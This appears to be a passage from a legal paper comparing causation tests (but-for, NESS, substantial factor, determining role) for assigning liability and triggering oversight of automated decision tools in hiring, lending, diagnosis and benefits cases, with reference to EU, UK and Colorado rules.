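The hospital could say that the patient would have gone home even without the software. That is a good answer to a complaint that the hospital should never have bought the software, but a poor one to a complaint that the software was faulty. Without the fault, the software would have classified the tumour as suspicious, and a doctor who follows the software would then have ordered more tests. Using the correct output as the baseline therefore shows that the fault mattered here, whereas it cleared the vendor in the case of the loan applicant whom the software wrongly graded E.

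The output is a NESS cause because the doctor accepted it. The doctor's own judgement would have led to the same mistake but was never used, much like the unread files at lender A. In both cases, a court would probably not apply the wording of the Second Restatement literally. If the doctor had reached a diagnosis before opening the software's result, the software would have contributed much less. Its failure to warn could still be a cause, since a correct warning might have made the doctor look again.

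Judging whether the software plays a determining role requires a record of how often the doctor departs from it, not just one scan. The UK regulator, the ICO, says medical software can make automated decisions, and gives the example of a system that predicts patients' risk levels and triages them without meaningful human involvement.

### A refusal inside a draft letter

The draft letter is easier to classify than the summary because it contains a result to compare with the official's decision, and the summary doesn't. A benefits office can count how often officials send the letter with that result unchanged. This gives an agreement rate, even if nobody calls the letter a recommendation.

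Baum and Laux distinguish people who could in principle have formed the same judgement independently from people whose judgement could not have had the same content without the system. An official who has read the medical reports belongs in the first group. One who knows the applicant only through the summary is much closer to the second, and has no independent view to check the letter against.

The but-for test works better here than one might expect, because the original file still exists after the harm. If the summary left out a hospital stay, another official could read the whole file, without seeing the letter, and decide the case again. That second decision would be better evidence than the first official's later account, though not proof, since the second official might be stricter or more generous.

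Benefit rules also make the NESS test easier to apply, because they usually list the conditions for a payment. If the rules require six months of illness and the summary wrongly reports four, the rule and the reported four months are together enough for a refusal, so a court doesn't have to guess how the official weighed the applicant's life story. But if the decision depends on whether the official finds the applicant credible, the test becomes as difficult as it was in *Loomis*.

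### Using the tests before deployment

A test that triggers oversight has to be based on the decision rule, the workflow and perhaps data from a pilot. It can cover some harmless systems if the resulting safeguards are not too expensive.

The determining-role test does fairly well on these demands. The workflow alone settles the shortlist case, since nobody plans to read applications below 20th place, and the lender's rule settles the two-vendor case. The other two cases need a pilot, but the hospital and the benefits office only have to count how often people depart from the output, not estimate what would have happened without it.

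A but-for pilot could be badly misleading. If the employer hid the ranking, at most ten of the 500 outcomes would change, because at most five people would lose an interview to five others. A regulator might conclude that the ranking hardly matters, although it determines which 480 applications nobody reads. Hiding one tool in the two-vendor case would not change the refusal, and hiding the software in the diagnosis case would not prevent the doctor's mistake.

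An employer could improve its pilot by measuring whose applications get read as well as who gets an interview. A hospital could improve its pilot by reversing the software's classifications on old scans to see whether doctors notice. But a lender with two tools would have to reverse both at once, since reversing only one would leave the other tool's mark in place.

The NESS test can be applied in advance if the organisation has a written decision rule, but it would cover nearly every advisory tool. The substantial factor test could exclude small contributions if the rule weights each contribution, but the benefits case has no weights to inspect.

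The acceptable amount of over-inclusion depends on what the trigger leads to. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), considers decisions that affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. Under the guidance, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell these people apart. That is reasonable when the safeguards are information, a chance to respond and human review on request. It would be much harder to accept if the result were a prohibition, as under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR.

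### Using the tests after harm

The determining-role test is less useful when a court must decide one person's case from whatever evidence survives. The test can show that a hospital usually follows its software, but a hospital that did so in 95% of cases may still have ignored the software in this one.

The NESS test is better at identifying who contributed, particularly in the two-vendor and diagnosis cases, while the but-for test is better at measuring what the person lost. A court may need both. For example, it could hold that the misread degree contributed to a rejection and still refuse to award a year's salary to someone who had a one in four chance of an interview.

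None of the tests divides blame fairly without some account of fault. When the software misreads a degree, the vendor's error and the employer's decision to read only 20 applications are both but-for causes of the application going unread, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the two-vendor case, each vendor has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even if only one was careless.

It is fair to blame the employer for relying on a ranking it had never tested, because it knew that nobody would read 480 applications. The vendor is more to blame if it promised that the software could read foreign degrees and the software couldn't. In the diagnosis case, a court would ask whether a careful doctor would have spotted the tumour. If so, the doctor and the vendor may both be at fault. If not, there is little reason to blame the doctor for agreeing with the software, and the case against the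 vendor depends on whether the software was defective.

The substantial factor test lets a court take such differences into account when it divides liability, but it doesn't tell the court how.

### Token reviewers, split scores and new labels

Organisations can arrange their work to stay below a threshold, most simply by using a token reviewer. The employer tells someone to open each of the 480 applications and click "reject" after two seconds. This defeats a test that requires only a human step. It can also defeat the but-for test, because the reviewer may later say that a proper reading would have led to the same rejection.

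The determining-role test is harder to defeat in this way, since a low rank still leads to rejection. But a reviewer could send 60 of the 480 low-ranked applications forward at random. The rejection rate for low-ranked applicants would then fall to 87.5%, which a court might not call "almost all", even though nobody had exercised judgement. Under the NESS test, the rank would still be a cause of the other 420 rejections. The ICO addresses token review by requiring meaningful involvement in every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

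Splitting a score among several tools works differently. Suppose a lender replaces its software with three tools and refuses anyone who gets at least two marks. Of 1,000 applicants, 40 get three marks and 150 get exactly two, with 50 for each pair of tools. Each tool also marks 110 people that neither of the others marks.

Each tool marks 250 people, and the lender refuses 140 of them, or 56%. No single tool seems to play a determining role, even though the three together determine all 190 refusals. For the 40 people with three marks, no single mark is a but-for cause of the refusal either. The NESS test counts every mark that contributed to a refusal as a cause. It would still do so if the lender split the score among twenty tools, but a court using the substantial factor test might then dismiss each contribution as trivial.

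The best remedy is to assess the tools together, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do under the EU AI Act. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, they count as one system. A module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. If a court assessed the three marks together, the refusal rate would be 100%, and removing all three would be the right comparison for the but-for test.

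It may be unclear who is responsible for the combined system, since each vendor may know nothing about the other tools. But the European Commission points out that a business can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that turns ordinary tools into a credit assessment could take on those duties.

A vendor can also remove the word "recommendation" and call its product a summary. This defeats rules that depend on labels, such as the exclusion in Colorado's new Act for tools used solely to summarise information for human review. The change also makes the determining-role test harder to apply, because there is no recommended result to count. The but-for and NESS tests still work in principle, but the applicant has to find out what the summary left out.

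The European Commission bases the exemption from its high-risk rules on what the output contains. A chatbot that tells a benefits official the applicant's age can be exempt, but not one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility. A tool that summarises medical reports can be exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The letter in the benefits case goes further than any of the exempt examples because it proposes a result for a particular person.

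The exemption for summaries depends on the official reviewing the reports, but a busy official may read only the summary. A vendor could write "the official must check the source documents" in its instructions and rely on a token review to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission says that a vendor can't escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere, but this doesn't cover a vendor that gives the instruction in good faith when officials ignore it.

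Another option is to replace the AI with fixed scoring rules. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt warned that laws limited to data-driven systems would leave a gap for simpler decision-support software. The AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. All four tests would still apply to fixed rules, because none depends on how the software works.

### Published criteria applied to the cases

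The European Commission proposes a threshold that depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. A tool that produces a "top 5" list of candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override the list. The tool need only "appreciably" influence the process. The ranking in the shortlist case therefore qualifies. Both tools in the two-vendor case also qualify, because they assess people's creditworthiness. Diagnostic software would usually have to qualify by a separate route, as a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. In the benefits case, the draft letter should make the whole system high-risk, while a summary alone might be exempt.

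This trigger is practical because it gives an answer in most of the cases without anyone having to measure influence. It also creates a record, since a provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons and register the system. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. But the provider makes the first assessment itself, and the draft guidelines are not binding. They also don't cover who should be liable when something goes wrong.

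Palmiotto would look at how a system's output enters the process instead of relying on one threshold. She reports that the European Commission once described automated case allocation as low risk because an official who received an unsuitable case could redirect it. That reasoning may be fair when every application reaches an official. It fails in the shortlist case, where nobody receives the 480 applications or can redirect them. Her category of automated triage therefore needs a distinction between choosing who reads a file and choosing whether anyone reads it.

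Requiring organisations to keep logs would help regulators and courts. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. In the shortlist case, a useful log would show that nobody opened the 480 applications. In the two-vendor case, it would show which marks the lender had used. In the diagnosis case, it would record whether the doctor examined the scan before seeing the output. In the benefits case, it would record which original documents the official opened.

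Du and Chen's system reports separately whether someone breached a duty and whether the breach made a difference, so it could record that a vendor was careless without treating the carelessness as the cause of a loss. When records are missing, the system widens the range of possible responsibility instead of clearing anyone, so an employer could not improve its position by deleting the log that showed who had read what.

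Logs still can't record what a person was thinking. A doctor who looks at a scan for five minutes may already have the software's answer in mind, and the log wouldn't show that. In the benefits case, a record of every message would show that the summary omitted a hospital stay, but not whether the official would have cared about it.

Rules that shift the burden of proof can deal with some of this uncertainty, but under Colorado's draft rules, the presumption of influence applies only if the decision-maker reviewed the output. A recruiter who never scrolled past 20th place could argue that the presumption doesn't cover the other 480 applicants, whom the ranking affected most. It would be better if the presumption covered people whom the software removed from view.

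The German presumption works well for two credit agencies. If both send low scores before a refusal, a court can presume that each score influenced the refusal. To rebut this, an agency should have to show that the bank did not rely on its score. Proof that the other score would have been enough should not rebut the presumption, because it shows only that the refusal had two sufficient causes.

Both presumptions fit the benefits case badly because the applicant has no score or labelled recommendation to point to. She would first need to know that a language model had summarised her file and drafted the letter. Those facts could instead trigger a presumption, which the office could rebut by showing that the official had read the medical reports and decided before opening the draft.
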